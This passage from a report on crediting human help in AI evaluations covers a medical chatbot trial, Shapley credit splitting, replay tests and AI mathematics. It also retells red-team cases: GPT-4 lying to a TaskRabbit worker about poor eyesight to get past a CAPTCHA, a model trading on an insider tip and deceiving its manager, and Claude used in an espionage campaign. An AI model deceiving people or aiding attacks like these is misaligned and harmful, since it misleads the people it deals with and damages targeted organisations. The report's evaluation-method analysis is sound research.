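A human user can lower the result by much more than this. Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios written by doctors, then named the likely condition and decided what to do about it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes it as the largest user study of its kind. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were leading models in late 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

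When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named the right condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models named it less than 34.5 per cent of the time. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models alone chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, more than 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent for people using them. The control group named the right condition more often than the chatbot users did, at 47 per cent according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

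heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports that the models named a correct condition in 65 to 73 per cent of the conversations. So accuracy fell from 95 to about 70 per cent while people were describing the problem, and then to under 35 per cent while they were deciding what to believe. In about half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a right answer, the person did not end up with it.

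Both the people and the models contributed to these losses. The researchers inspected 30 conversations by hand, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). The university reports that people didn't know what to tell the models, that small changes in wording changed the models' answers, and that the models mixed good advice with bad. Science News describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One told GPT-4o that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model correctly advised getting help at once. The other called it a terrible headache, and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

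The second user left out the word "suddenly", but a doctor would have asked, so bad prompting does not explain the whole gap. Taking a patient's history is part of medicine, and the direct test did not assess it because a doctor had already chosen the relevant facts and written them down. In that sense, the model-alone score of 95 per cent also depended on human help, supplied in the task statement.

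Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, call the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a usable description of the problem the *preformulation gap*. They tested three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that open with messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A general instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced this to 0 of 12, so part of the problem was how the models were prompted. But the instruction didn't reliably make the models ask for the decisive fact. In one case, a vomiting patient was a diabetic who had skipped insulin. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

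Hua and colleagues used scripted and simulated patients and ran each case once per model and condition, so their study isn't a replication of the Oxford trial. Nobody seems to have repeated that trial with human users and newer models. The 60-point gap is therefore a finding about models from 2024, and the gap with current models may or may not be much smaller.

### When a user makes the result worse

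Suppose the person has described the problem and the model has answered. Let a be the probability that the model's answer is right, r the probability that the person rejects a right answer, and c the probability that the person turns a wrong answer into a right one. The pair's accuracy is then

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The person improves on the model only if the gains, (1 − a)c, exceed the losses, ar. The table shows how many of the model's errors a person must fix to break even when she rejects one in ten of its right answers.

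| Model's accuracy | Share of the model's errors she must fix |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | Impossible |

The same person, checking answers in the same way, improves a weak model's results but worsens a strong model's. When the model is 95 per cent accurate, she rejects right answers worth 9.5 percentage points and has only 5 points of wrong ones to fix. As models improve, users who don't change how they check answers will make results worse more often, which may partly explain what happened to the biology novices.

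Doctors working with a model don't reliably beat the model alone, even though expertise should help, because an expert rejects fewer right answers and fixes more wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, working with AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but they had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

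People can do well with a model when they know what information matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model got 77.5 per cent right, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention, and nearly all of these students had used language models before. Either could explain why they did so much better than the Oxford volunteers, as could differences in the models and cases.

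### Which score to use for risk

If a health service plans to offer a chatbot to the public, the assisted score is the relevant one, because patients will describe their own headaches. A model that scores 95 per cent on doctors' descriptions may still advise some patients with a brain bleed to go to bed.

The assisted score can greatly underestimate what someone could achieve by deliberately misusing the model. An attacker can get the model-alone score without any skill by pasting in the question and accepting the first answer. If the model alone scores 49 per cent and assisted novices score 25 per cent, a safety team that reports only the assisted score misses an ability that its own participants had access to. On tasks like these tests, the team should treat the higher of the two scores as a minimum estimate of what an attacker could achieve, and a skilled elicitor might exceed both.

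The model-alone score is also limited, because it comes from well-written exam questions that an attacker wouldn't be given. An attacker has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask and supply the relevant details, as patients do. Someone also has to do the laboratory work, which is where novices struggled in the Active Site trial. A high model-alone score on written questions therefore doesn't set a minimum for the success of a whole project. To estimate that success, testers could give people a goal instead of a question and compare novices with a team that includes a skilled elicitor.

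### Two abilities in the same person

People using the same model get very different results, partly because they differ in how well they can do the task alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to separate this ability from skill at working with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

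Their method comes from educational testing. In its simplest form, it relates the probability p of a right answer to the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, θ (theta) for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with a model. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73 per cent. Because the equation accounts for difficulty, getting easy questions with the model doesn't inflate a person's κ. The version with two abilities was clearly better than a version with one at predicting answers not used to fit it.

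The correlation between solo and assisted ability was 0.34, so solo ability predicted about 12 per cent (the square of the correlation) of the variation in assisted ability. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, and solo ability predicted about 41 per cent. The second figure deserves more weight because most people had answered only three questions alone, too few to measure ability well. It still leaves a lot of room for someone who is mediocre alone to be among the best with a model.

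Unlike in the biology trial, people working with the model did better than the model alone. By themselves, people got 55.5 per cent of the questions right and GPT-4o got 71 per cent. People also improved with GPT-4o's help on questions it couldn't solve by itself. Copying its answers can't explain that, though asking it again in different words might. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to older experiments in which people received fixed AI advice and couldn't reply. In those experiments, people did worse than they would have alone on every question the AI got wrong. The chance to argue with the model may explain the difference, but the tasks and AI systems also differed.

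Working with people also shrank the gap between models. GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8B by 32 points when both worked alone, but by about six when each worked with people. An evaluator who ranks models by their solo scores may therefore learn little about which one her staff should use. The gap shrinks like this only if the people are good enough to make up for the weaker model, so it would not do so on virology questions if the users knew no virology.

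Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each person's prompts for signs of *theory of mind*, here meaning that the user considers what the AI knows and adapts the request to it. People with higher ratings gained more from working with AI. But the ratings are based on the prompts, so a high rating may simply reflect well-specified requests, which would get better answers whatever the user was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't establish a causal effect.

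In the warehouse example, suppose two engineers each repair 8 of the 20 planted faults alone, but with the model one repairs 16 and the other 11. They used the same model and had the same solo score, so neither factor can explain the five-fault gap. If the gap persists on new faults, it measures a difference in their skill at working with the model. An evaluator could give every participant a short test with the model on unrelated problems, use the scores to estimate κ, and report the main result separately for low and high scorers.

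### Counting the minutes

A person can also spend more or less time helping. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes *centaur evaluations*, in which testers score a human and an AI working as a team, under fixed rules about who takes part, what each can see and do, and how to mark the result. The proposal borrows an economist's description of a factory:

Y = f(K, L)

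Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computing, measured for example in tokens, and L is minutes of human time. Each model has its own function f. Setting K to zero gives the score of the person working alone, f(0, L), and setting L to zero gives that of the model alone, f(K, 0). The lab also wants testers to report the gain from one more minute of human time, or its marginal value.

In an invented version of the warehouse test, the computing budget stays fixed and the engineer gets more and more time per fault.

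| Engineer's minutes per fault | Faults repaired, of 20 | Change per extra minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | |
| 5 | 10 | −0.20 |
| 30 | 13 | +0.12 |
| 120 | 14 | +0.01 |

With five minutes, the engineer can reject a repair that looks odd but can't test it, and the pair does worse than the model alone. With half an hour, she can run the program, and the pair does better than the model. The manager learns that he should either give her enough time to test repairs or let the model work alone, and that extending her time to two hours adds little. He couldn't have learned this from one assisted score measured at a single time limit.

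However, minutes are a poor measure of the knowledge people contribute. The engineer who planted the fault needs only a few seconds to type "race condition", and those seconds would appear extremely productive. L also leaves out time that people spent before the test began. The Oxford models had an L of zero when they scored 94.9 per cent, but a doctor had already spent time turning each illness into a clear description. Testers should therefore count the minutes spent preparing a task, at least where an ordinary user would have to do that work. The Stanford lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, so it is not yet clear how well anyone can estimate these curves. Each row of the table needs its own group of engineers or its own set of faults.

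### Sharing out the credit

Suppose a person alone succeeds at 5 per cent of tasks, a model alone at 2 per cent and the two together at 60 per cent, and that no task succeeds when neither takes part. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, can be used to divide the 60 per cent between them. It gives each party the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

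| Order | Person adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first, then model | 5 | 55 |
| Model first, then person | 58 | 2 |
| Average | 31.5 | 28.5 |

The person gets 31.5 points and the model 28.5, for a total of 60. The same numbers can also be reached by giving each party its solo score plus half of the remaining points. The solo scores are 5 for the person and 2 for the model, which leaves 53 points, so each gets another 26.5.

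The equal division of those 53 points is a convention. Experiments can establish causal effects, such as that removing the model lowers the score by 55 points and removing the person lowers it by 58. These effects add up to 113 because most of the successes needed both parties and so count twice. No experiment could show that 26.5 of the shared points came from the person. Shapley proved in 1953 that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, such as that two parties who add the same amount in every combination get equal shares. The proof is a reason to think the rule fair, and people may sensibly agree on it before dividing a prize. They could also agree to divide the 60 points in proportion to the solo scores, which would give the person 42.9 and the model 17.1 from the same data.

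The split also depends on how many parties we count. Suppose we list the scaffold separately from the model, and neither achieves anything without the other. Averaging over all six possible orders then gives the person 22.7 points, the model 18.7 and the scaffold 18.7. The person gets almost nine points less credit than before, although nobody did anything differently.

A safety team should be especially careful with these numbers. The model succeeds 2 per cent of the time by itself and 60 per cent with this person, and either figure could inform a decision. The statement "the model contributed 28.5 points" could be mistaken for a measure of what the model can do, but 28.5 doesn't correspond to any situation that will occur.

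The rule gives stranger answers when the pair does worse than the model alone. In the version of the warehouse example where this happens, the engineer alone repairs 8 faults, the model alone repairs 11 and the pair repairs 10. A standard code checker repairs 1 without either of them, which leaves 9 to share. The engineer adds 7 if she comes first and takes away 1 if she comes second, so her share is the average, 3, and the model's share is 6. She gets a third of the credit even though the model would have repaired one more fault without her, because the average includes what she adds when the model is absent.

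In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot scored 47 per cent, the models alone scored 94.9 per cent when given a doctor's description, and people using the models scored at most 34.5 per cent. Taking 34.5 as the joint score and zero as the starting point, the person's share is −6.7 points and the model's is 41.2. These add up to 34.5, but they credit the model with more than the whole joint score, even though people did worse with a chatbot than without one. A health service would do better to compare the joint score directly with the other two scores. It was 12.5 points lower than the score for people without a chatbot and about 60 points lower than the score for the models alone.

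## Red-team exercises and the record of human intervention

Many of the best-known stories about what AI can do come from *red-teaming*, in which a skilled person probes a model for dangerous abilities or weaknesses and reports what she finds. Red-teaming usually has no control group, and the red-teamer can change her approach at any time.

### What a single success proves

A red-team success is an *existence proof* that the person and the model, working together with the tools they had, can get that result. It doesn't show how often they would succeed again. It also doesn't show whether either could have succeeded alone, because nobody tested that.

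Summerfield and colleagues discuss an exercise in which a model managed a pretend share portfolio, traded on an insider tip and then gave its manager a false explanation. The researchers who reported the exercise called it an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour is in practice.

The person's contribution is often visible in the finding itself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, "especially if teamed with a human editor", who would correct the model's text and select from it. The card also reports that GPT-4 could draft realistic phishing emails if it had task-specific information, namely suitable background knowledge about the target. OpenAI warned that its examples were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular risks.

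A single red-team success is still valuable to a safety team because it refutes a company's claim that nobody could get dangerous help from its model. This holds even if the red-teamer supplied the ideas, since an attacker may have the same ones. A failed exercise is much weaker evidence, because the next red-teamer may think of something better. But it is misleading to report a success as a fact about the model alone when a person helped produce it.

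### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the popular version of a story from March 2023, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and when the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Vice reported that GPT-4 had misled the worker, and Futurism called the model "seriously crafty".

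The story comes from a four-point summary in OpenAI's system card, which begins when the model messages the worker and omits the steps that led to the message. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives a fuller account and includes a partly redacted transcript. ARC Evals ran the test and later became METR.

In their opening prompt, the researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Its task was to hire a human to open an account there. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it in the prompt. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed, clicked and took screenshots as it instructed, then described each page in text. The model wrote the advert, offered $20 and picked a worker, who soon reported that the account was ready.

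When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. It proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher replaced this proposal with a note, written as if it were the model's own reasoning, that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle from a screenshot. The worker asked about robots, with a laugh, only after the website showed a second puzzle. By the time the model had the second answer and had left a review and a tip, the puzzle had expired. The researcher stopped there, so the model never logged in.

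| Contribution | Who made it | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to use 2Captcha | Researchers | Hint |
| Deciding to hire a person to open the account | Researchers | Decomposition |
| Supplying the TaskRabbit account, false name and debit card | Researchers | Work done by hand |
| Typing, clicking and taking screenshots | A researcher, at the model's command | Work done by hand |
| Writing the advert, setting the fee and picking the worker | Model | None |
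| Thinking of the worker when the login failed | A researcher | Hint and correction |
| Inventing the excuse about eyesight | Model | None |

Summerfield and colleagues correctly object that people who repeat the story seldom mention that the researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They also state that nobody can tell whether a researcher encouraged the model to lie, because the prompts and transcript are not public. This is only partly right. ARC Evals published a transcript that marks the reasoning step its researcher wrote, and it does not attribute the excuse to the researcher. But ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts, and the false human name may have nudged the model towards posing as a human.

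Futurism made the opposite mistake and credited the researchers with the model's idea. It reported that somebody had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. According to the system card, the prompt only asked the model to reason out loud, and the model itself produced the plan to deceive the worker.

ARC Evals allowed the help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of models at the time, and it considered the obstacles fairly trivial. Under METR's later rules, the login step looks like a real failure, because the model had already read that it could not solve CAPTCHAs but did not use that information, and the researcher's reminder about the worker would not have helped with any other task. The same system card reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, which readers would not learn from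 the anecdote alone.

### How much of a spying campaign the model did

Dividing the credit is harder when the investigator sees only one side of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used the company's Claude models against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It credits the AI with 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and puts the people's share at 10 to 20 per cent of total effort. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. They chose the targets, approved each escalation and decided which data to take.

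Anthropic based the shares on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It also gave example timings for two phases. In one, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, the AI worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. If the AI's shorter times went with the operator's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, the operator supplied about 3 to 5 per cent of the total time, well below Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent of the effort. Both figures could be right, because effort is not the same as time and these phases may not be typical.

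Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that several academics questioned the percentages. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept because the model's errors reportedly needed manual correction. She thought the operation was a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but argued that critics were missing the novelty of an AI largely running the coordination.

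SC Media pointed to a tension in Anthropic's account. Anthropic credits Claude with most of the work but also reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, so the operators had to check its results carefully.

That checking may have happened out of Anthropic's sight, because the company sees only how people use Claude. An operator who spent an afternoon testing a result on his own computer, or a month building the software that divided the work into tasks, would have sent no requests to count. Leaving out such work makes the model's share look larger. The pace of the operation is also easy to misreport. SC Media quoted a rate of "thousands of requests per second", but Anthropic's full report gives thousands of requests in total at the peak, at several operations per second.

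### Actions, time and decisive ideas

Even a complete record would not yield a single percentage for the model's share of the work. Suppose that in the warehouse session the model opens files, edits code and runs tests 594 times over two hours, while the engineer sends 6 messages and works for 30 minutes. The repair depends on four ideas: the fault is a race condition, a script can reproduce it on demand, two particular routines collide, and adding a delay will not fix it. The engineer supplied all of these except which two routines collide.

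| Measure | Engineer | Model | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 6 | 594 | 99% |
| Working time | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 80% |
| Decisive ideas | 3 | 1 | 25% |

Counting actions gives more credit to whoever works in smaller steps. If the model had searched 500 files with one script instead of opening them one by one, its count would have fallen from 594 to 95 for the same work. Counting hours gives more credit to whoever is slower. Counting ideas comes closest to what people usually mean by credit, but somebody has to decide what counts as one idea and whether the repair depended on it.

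Counting decision points can understate or overstate the human contribution. The choice of target shapes everything that follows, so counting it as one decision among six understates its importance. But an operator who approves every request adds no information, even if the software cannot continue without her approval.

The right measure of human help depends on the decision. A manager who wants to know how many sessions one engineer can supervise needs to know how much time the engineer spent on each. To judge whether a less knowledgeable engineer would have succeeded, the manager needs to know which ideas came from the engineer and which came from the model.

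### Coding a transcript

Finding the ideas requires reading the record line by line. Social scientists analyze interviews by *coding* them, which means giving each passage labels from a fixed list. In an AI session, the passages to label are all of the human's contributions, including messages, edits to the model's text, actions done by hand and decisions to restart.

The list can include the five kinds of help from the warehouse session, along with approvals, equipment repairs and instructions that would suit any task. Each entry should also record what the person knew at the time.

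| What the engineer did | Label | What she knew |
|---|---|---|
| Told the model to look for a race condition | Hint | She had planted the fault |
| Restarted a crashed test server | Equipment repair | Nothing about the fault was needed |
| Rejected the half-second delay | Correction, with a reason | She had planted the fault, but experience would have been enough |
| Kept one repair out of ten | Selection | She had the results of the hidden tests |

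The last column separates help that an experienced customer could give from help that needs the answer key.

Two people should code the record independently, without knowing whether the session succeeded, because a message looks cleverer to a reader who knows that it worked. They will sometimes disagree for good reasons. In the TaskRabbit transcript, ARC Evals describes the reasoning step its researcher supplied as a hint. The step was also a correction, because it replaced a wrong one, and arguably work done by hand, because the researcher did the model's reasoning for it. The coders should therefore be able to give a passage more than one label.

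They can then report how far they agreed using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. If they gave the same main label to 85 of 100 passages and would have matched on 40 by chance, kappa is (85 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 75 per cent. A low value suggests that the labels are too vague to support any claim about who did what.

The record should also include failed sessions. If the same hint appears in one success and nine failures, it was not enough by itself, but a reader who sees only the success may think it solved the problem. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. METR asks evaluators to explain every failed run in writing.

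Evaluators have already tried part of this method. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) sorted human interventions by type in 48 runs, including failed ones, and published the transcripts. By then they had stopped helping agents that got stuck and altered a model's behaviour only to get past refusals, so their results are much easier to interpret than the TaskRabbit episode. The column for what the person knew and the use of two independent coders are proposals borrowed from ordinary research practice.

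### Replaying a session without the hint

A *replay test* measures how much a message mattered, which coders can't tell from reading and labeling it. The evaluator restores the program, the conversation and the scaffold to their state just before the message, then lets the model continue many times with the message and many times without it. Nobody helps the model after that point, and every run has the same limits on time and tokens.

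Suppose the model repairs the warehouse fault in 14 of 20 runs with the hint about a race condition and in 2 of 20 without it. The hint raised the success rate from 10 to 70 per cent, an estimated gain of 60 percentage points. If the hint made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 4,000 such tests.

The size of the effect is much less certain.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
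|---|---|---|
| Success with the hint | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Success without it | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Difference | 60 points | 30 to 77 points |
| Ratio | 7 times | 1.8 to 27 times |

The ratio is especially uncertain because it depends on only two unaided successes, so anyone who converts it into bits should give a range. With 200 runs in each condition and the same success rates, the interval for the difference would narrow to 52–67 points. The original session should not count among the 14 successes, because the engineer chose to replay it after seeing it succeed.

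Those two unaided successes also matter to a safety team. At a 10 per cent success rate, an attacker who ran the model 20 times without the hint would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, which he could use if he recognised it. If the true rate is 3 per cent, his chance is a little under half.

As with the ladder of hints, the evaluator should also check whether any interruption at all would have helped, for instance by sending "consider another explanation" in a third set of runs.

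In a session with several interventions, two hints may each give away the answer. Removing either one then changes nothing, so both look useless until the evaluator removes them together. Removing an earlier message may also leave later ones making no sense, such as a message rejecting a half-second delay that the model never suggested. The evaluator can avoid this by starting with the last intervention. To test an earlier one, she can compare runs that get that message and no further help with runs that get no help from that point on.

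A replay also requires restoring the original surroundings. The engineer can copy her program, but ARC Evals could not have made the TaskRabbit worker forget the conversation and start again. ARC Evals describes only one sequence, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-4 would have gone back to the worker by itself after its plan to use another copy failed. Anthropic could not rerun a spying campaign either, which is one reason to treat its percentages as rough estimates.

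The replay test is a proposed way to measure a person's contribution, and parts of it have precedents. METR's 2024 guidelines let evaluators patch a failure and continue from that point, and van Adrichem and colleagues suggested restarting models partway through successful sessions. The replay test adds a matched set of runs without the person's help.

### Keeping the answer from the operator

A replay may miss hints that the operator, the person who works with the model during the test, gives through her timing or by letting ideas pass without comment. *Blinding* addresses this by keeping the answer from her.

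Clever Hans, the horse that answered sums by following unintended cues, is the classic precedent. In 1904 a commission of experts observed the horse and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. The horse did well when the questioner knew it and almost always failed otherwise.

Tests of facilitated communication used an even more informative design. In this practice, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person who cannot speak, often because of autism or cerebral palsy, while the person types. Helpers reported that people whom others had thought incapable of fluent sentences were typing them. In controlled tests in the early 1990s, experimenters showed the helper and the typist one picture each, without letting either see the other's. When the pictures differed, the typed words tended to name the one the helper had seen. The words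 were coming from the helpers, though most of them believed the typists were producing them.

The simplest way to blind the engineer in the warehouse test is to have a colleague plant the fault and withhold the hidden tests until the session is over, so that the engineer can't use the results to guide the model.

Evaluators could also adapt the method used with the mismatched pictures. A colleague could tell some engineers the right kind of fault, tell others a wrong kind and tell the rest nothing. Suppose the three groups, working with their models, then repair 16, 6 and 11 faults out of 20. The rise from 11 to 16 would show how much the correct information helps, and the fall from 11 to 6 would show how far a mistaken engineer can mislead a model. Participants should agree beforehand that some of them may receive false information.

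Many red-team exercises have no answer key to hide from the person helping the model. Nobody knew in advance what GPT-4 would tell the worker, but the researcher who acted as its browser knew the purpose of the test. ARC Evals reported that this researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous. Someone who knew only the browser commands would have had less opportunity to steer the model. ARC Evals later developed a browsing tool, which removes the need for a person in that role.

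Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in research on whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A model does nothing until somebody prompts it, so researchers always contribute to the behaviour they report, as the trainers of the chimpanzee Nim did. Many of these studies also use elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to encourage bad behaviour. One person could write the scenario and another run it without knowing which behaviour would count as a finding, but the scenario itself might still lead the model towards that behaviour.

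This report also proposes blinding the operator, although evaluators already use related safeguards. Active Site hid group assignments from the people who marked its laboratory samples, which prevents biased marking but not accidental hints. METR's unattended runs have no operator, so no one can give such hints during the test.

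## Disputed credit for results in mathematics and science

An announcement that an AI has made a discovery, like a red-team finding, usually describes a single success, and the headline may leave out how people helped. But mathematicians and scientists sometimes publish their prompts and drafts, so readers can treat the discovery as a case report and look for the human contribution.

### Levels of autonomy and significance

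Google DeepMind's Aletheia is an agent for mathematical research. One part writes a proof, a second looks for errors and a third revises it. They repeat this until the second part approves the proof or the agent reaches a preset limit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) present Aletheia's results and suggest grading every AI-assisted result on two scales, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. The first scale is for autonomy.

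| Level | Who produced the mathematics |
|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People produced the core of it. Any AI contribution is minor, or routine work that they could have done themselves. |
| C, collaboration | People and AI both contributed something essential. |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI produced the core of it without essential human intervention. |

The second scale measures the significance of a result, regardless of who produced it. A Level 0 result has negligible novelty and would suit a contest or a student exercise. Level 1 is new but too slight for a research paper, and Level 2 is publishable in a reputable journal. Level 3 is a major advance of the kind published in the top five mathematics journals, and Level 4 is a once-in-a-generation breakthrough. In March 2026, Feng and colleagues placed none of their own results above Level 2. AI systems have since proved much harder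 theorems, but the scales can still describe those results.

The autonomy levels treat people and AI differently. For one paper, mathematicians replaced their own proof with a model's because they liked it better. They still graded the paper H2, because they could have supplied that part themselves. The definition of Level A includes no similar check of whether the AI could have supplied what the people did. Feng and colleagues also assign Level H when an AI only inspires a person's key idea, even if the research might never have happened otherwise. If evaluators applied the same rule in reverse, a hint that only inspired a model would leave its result at Level A. That would be wrong for the hint "race condition", which could decide whether the warehouse model succeeds.

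### Two papers and their interaction cards

A letter and a number can't show who did what, so Feng and colleagues add a *human-AI interaction card*. It lists in order what the people asked or did and what the AI returned. The card is much shorter than a transcript, and it links to the raw prompts and outputs so that readers can check it.

Their example of a paper made without human intervention, graded A2, calculates *eigenweights*, constants that appear in certain formulas in arithmetic geometry. The card has six entries. A person asked for the eigenweights of one family of mathematical groups, Type A, and Aletheia returned a fully correct solution. The person then asked about Types C and D, and Aletheia solved both with variants of the same method. The method came from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had left the problem open.

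Level A seems fair, though people still made several contributions. They chose the problem, and they wrote the final paper from Aletheia's output because they hold that only humans can take responsibility for a paper's contents. They also asked about one family at a time. If the later requests continued the same conversation, moving on to Type C would have signalled that the answer for Type A was acceptable. Asking this way probably revealed little, since the division into types is standard and Aletheia had already found its method by then.

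The card omits how the mathematicians chose the problem. They had earlier submitted one family of eigenweights, whose answer they knew, to an internal benchmark. At first no model could solve it, but the models made progress with more computing, and eventually one found the answer. The mathematicians therefore had good reason to think that the general problem was within reach when they gave it to Aletheia. Feng and colleagues add that on most problems in this wider benchmarking effort, the AI made no progress by itself. The eigenweights paper therefore shows that Aletheia could produce publishable mathematics, but not how often it would do so on problems chosen without such evidence.

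The collaboration example, graded C2, concerns *independent sets*, which are sets of points in a network, no two of which are directly connected. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo first asked Gemini Deep Think to prove an inequality, and it did. They then asked Aletheia for a harder extension. It returned an outline with the crucial ideas and several key intermediate statements, and the two mathematicians worked out the details. In places they kept only Aletheia's statements and devised new, simpler proofs.

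In the warehouse session, the engineer supplied the plan and the model did the detailed work. Here the AI supplied the plan, so the mathematicians would get more credit if it were measured by hours, and Aletheia would if it were measured by decisive ideas. A Level C rating sensibly avoids the choice between these measures, but a reader who wants to know what Aletheia could do alone still has to read the card. The card also omits that Lee and Seo gave the same request to other models and found only Aletheia's output useful.

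The Aletheia scaffold mattered in both papers. Feng and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model and a similar total amount of computing. Deep Think failed all three eigenweight questions, and it solved Lee and Seo's first question but not the harder one. Any credit given to the AI therefore belongs to the model running inside Aletheia.

### Screening 700 Erdős problems

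Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a public website. In December 2025, the DeepMind team ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open. They did this partly because people tend to announce only successes, which gives a poor picture of what AI can do.

| Stage | Number | Who did the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
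| Answers that looked potentially correct | 212 | Aletheia |
| Answers with a clear verdict | 200 | Mathematicians |
| Technically correct | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Correct and about the problem Erdős intended | 13 | Mathematicians |
| New solutions, including two partial ones | 4 | Mathematicians, after searching the literature |

People had to screen 212 answers to find four new solutions, or 53 for each. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant areas, made a quick first pass, which took until 21 December. Specialists then checked the remaining answers carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new.

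Aletheia's rejection of 488 problems counts as part of its performance, because it would do the same for any user. Humans did the later screening, and without it a user would have 212 plausible answers. Of those with a clear verdict, only 6.5 per cent properly solved the problem.

The team nevertheless graded the four new solutions as autonomous, at significance Level 0 or 1. This is reasonable for the proofs, since selecting a finished proof adds no steps to it, and people corrected only minor inaccuracies. But Feng and colleagues rightly call the whole exercise semi-autonomous, and a headline about "four problems solved autonomously" would be misleading because it omits three weeks or more of expert sorting.

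The other nine good answers were not new. In five cases Aletheia found an already published solution. In the other four it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. One of these problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school Olympiad team. Another was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently hadn't noticed that they were solving an Erdős problem.

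Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied the four solutions directly. But they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", because the model might have absorbed the solutions during training, perhaps through an intermediate source. In that case, the idea came from someone nobody in the session knew about. An interaction card can't record such a contribution, because the card covers only what happens from the first request onward.

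These figures are for a model from November 2025. The team had a substantially stronger model two months later, so one in fifteen is not a reliable estimate for current systems.

### Two hints at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, days after the International Mathematical Olympiad released its problems, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that Google's model had solved five of the six. They used a scaffold in which the model writes a solution, improves it, checks it for errors and revises it. The scaffold accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times. This procedure would suit any problem, but they also added a sentence of advice telling the model to try induction on Problem 1, and another to try analytic geometry on Problem 2.

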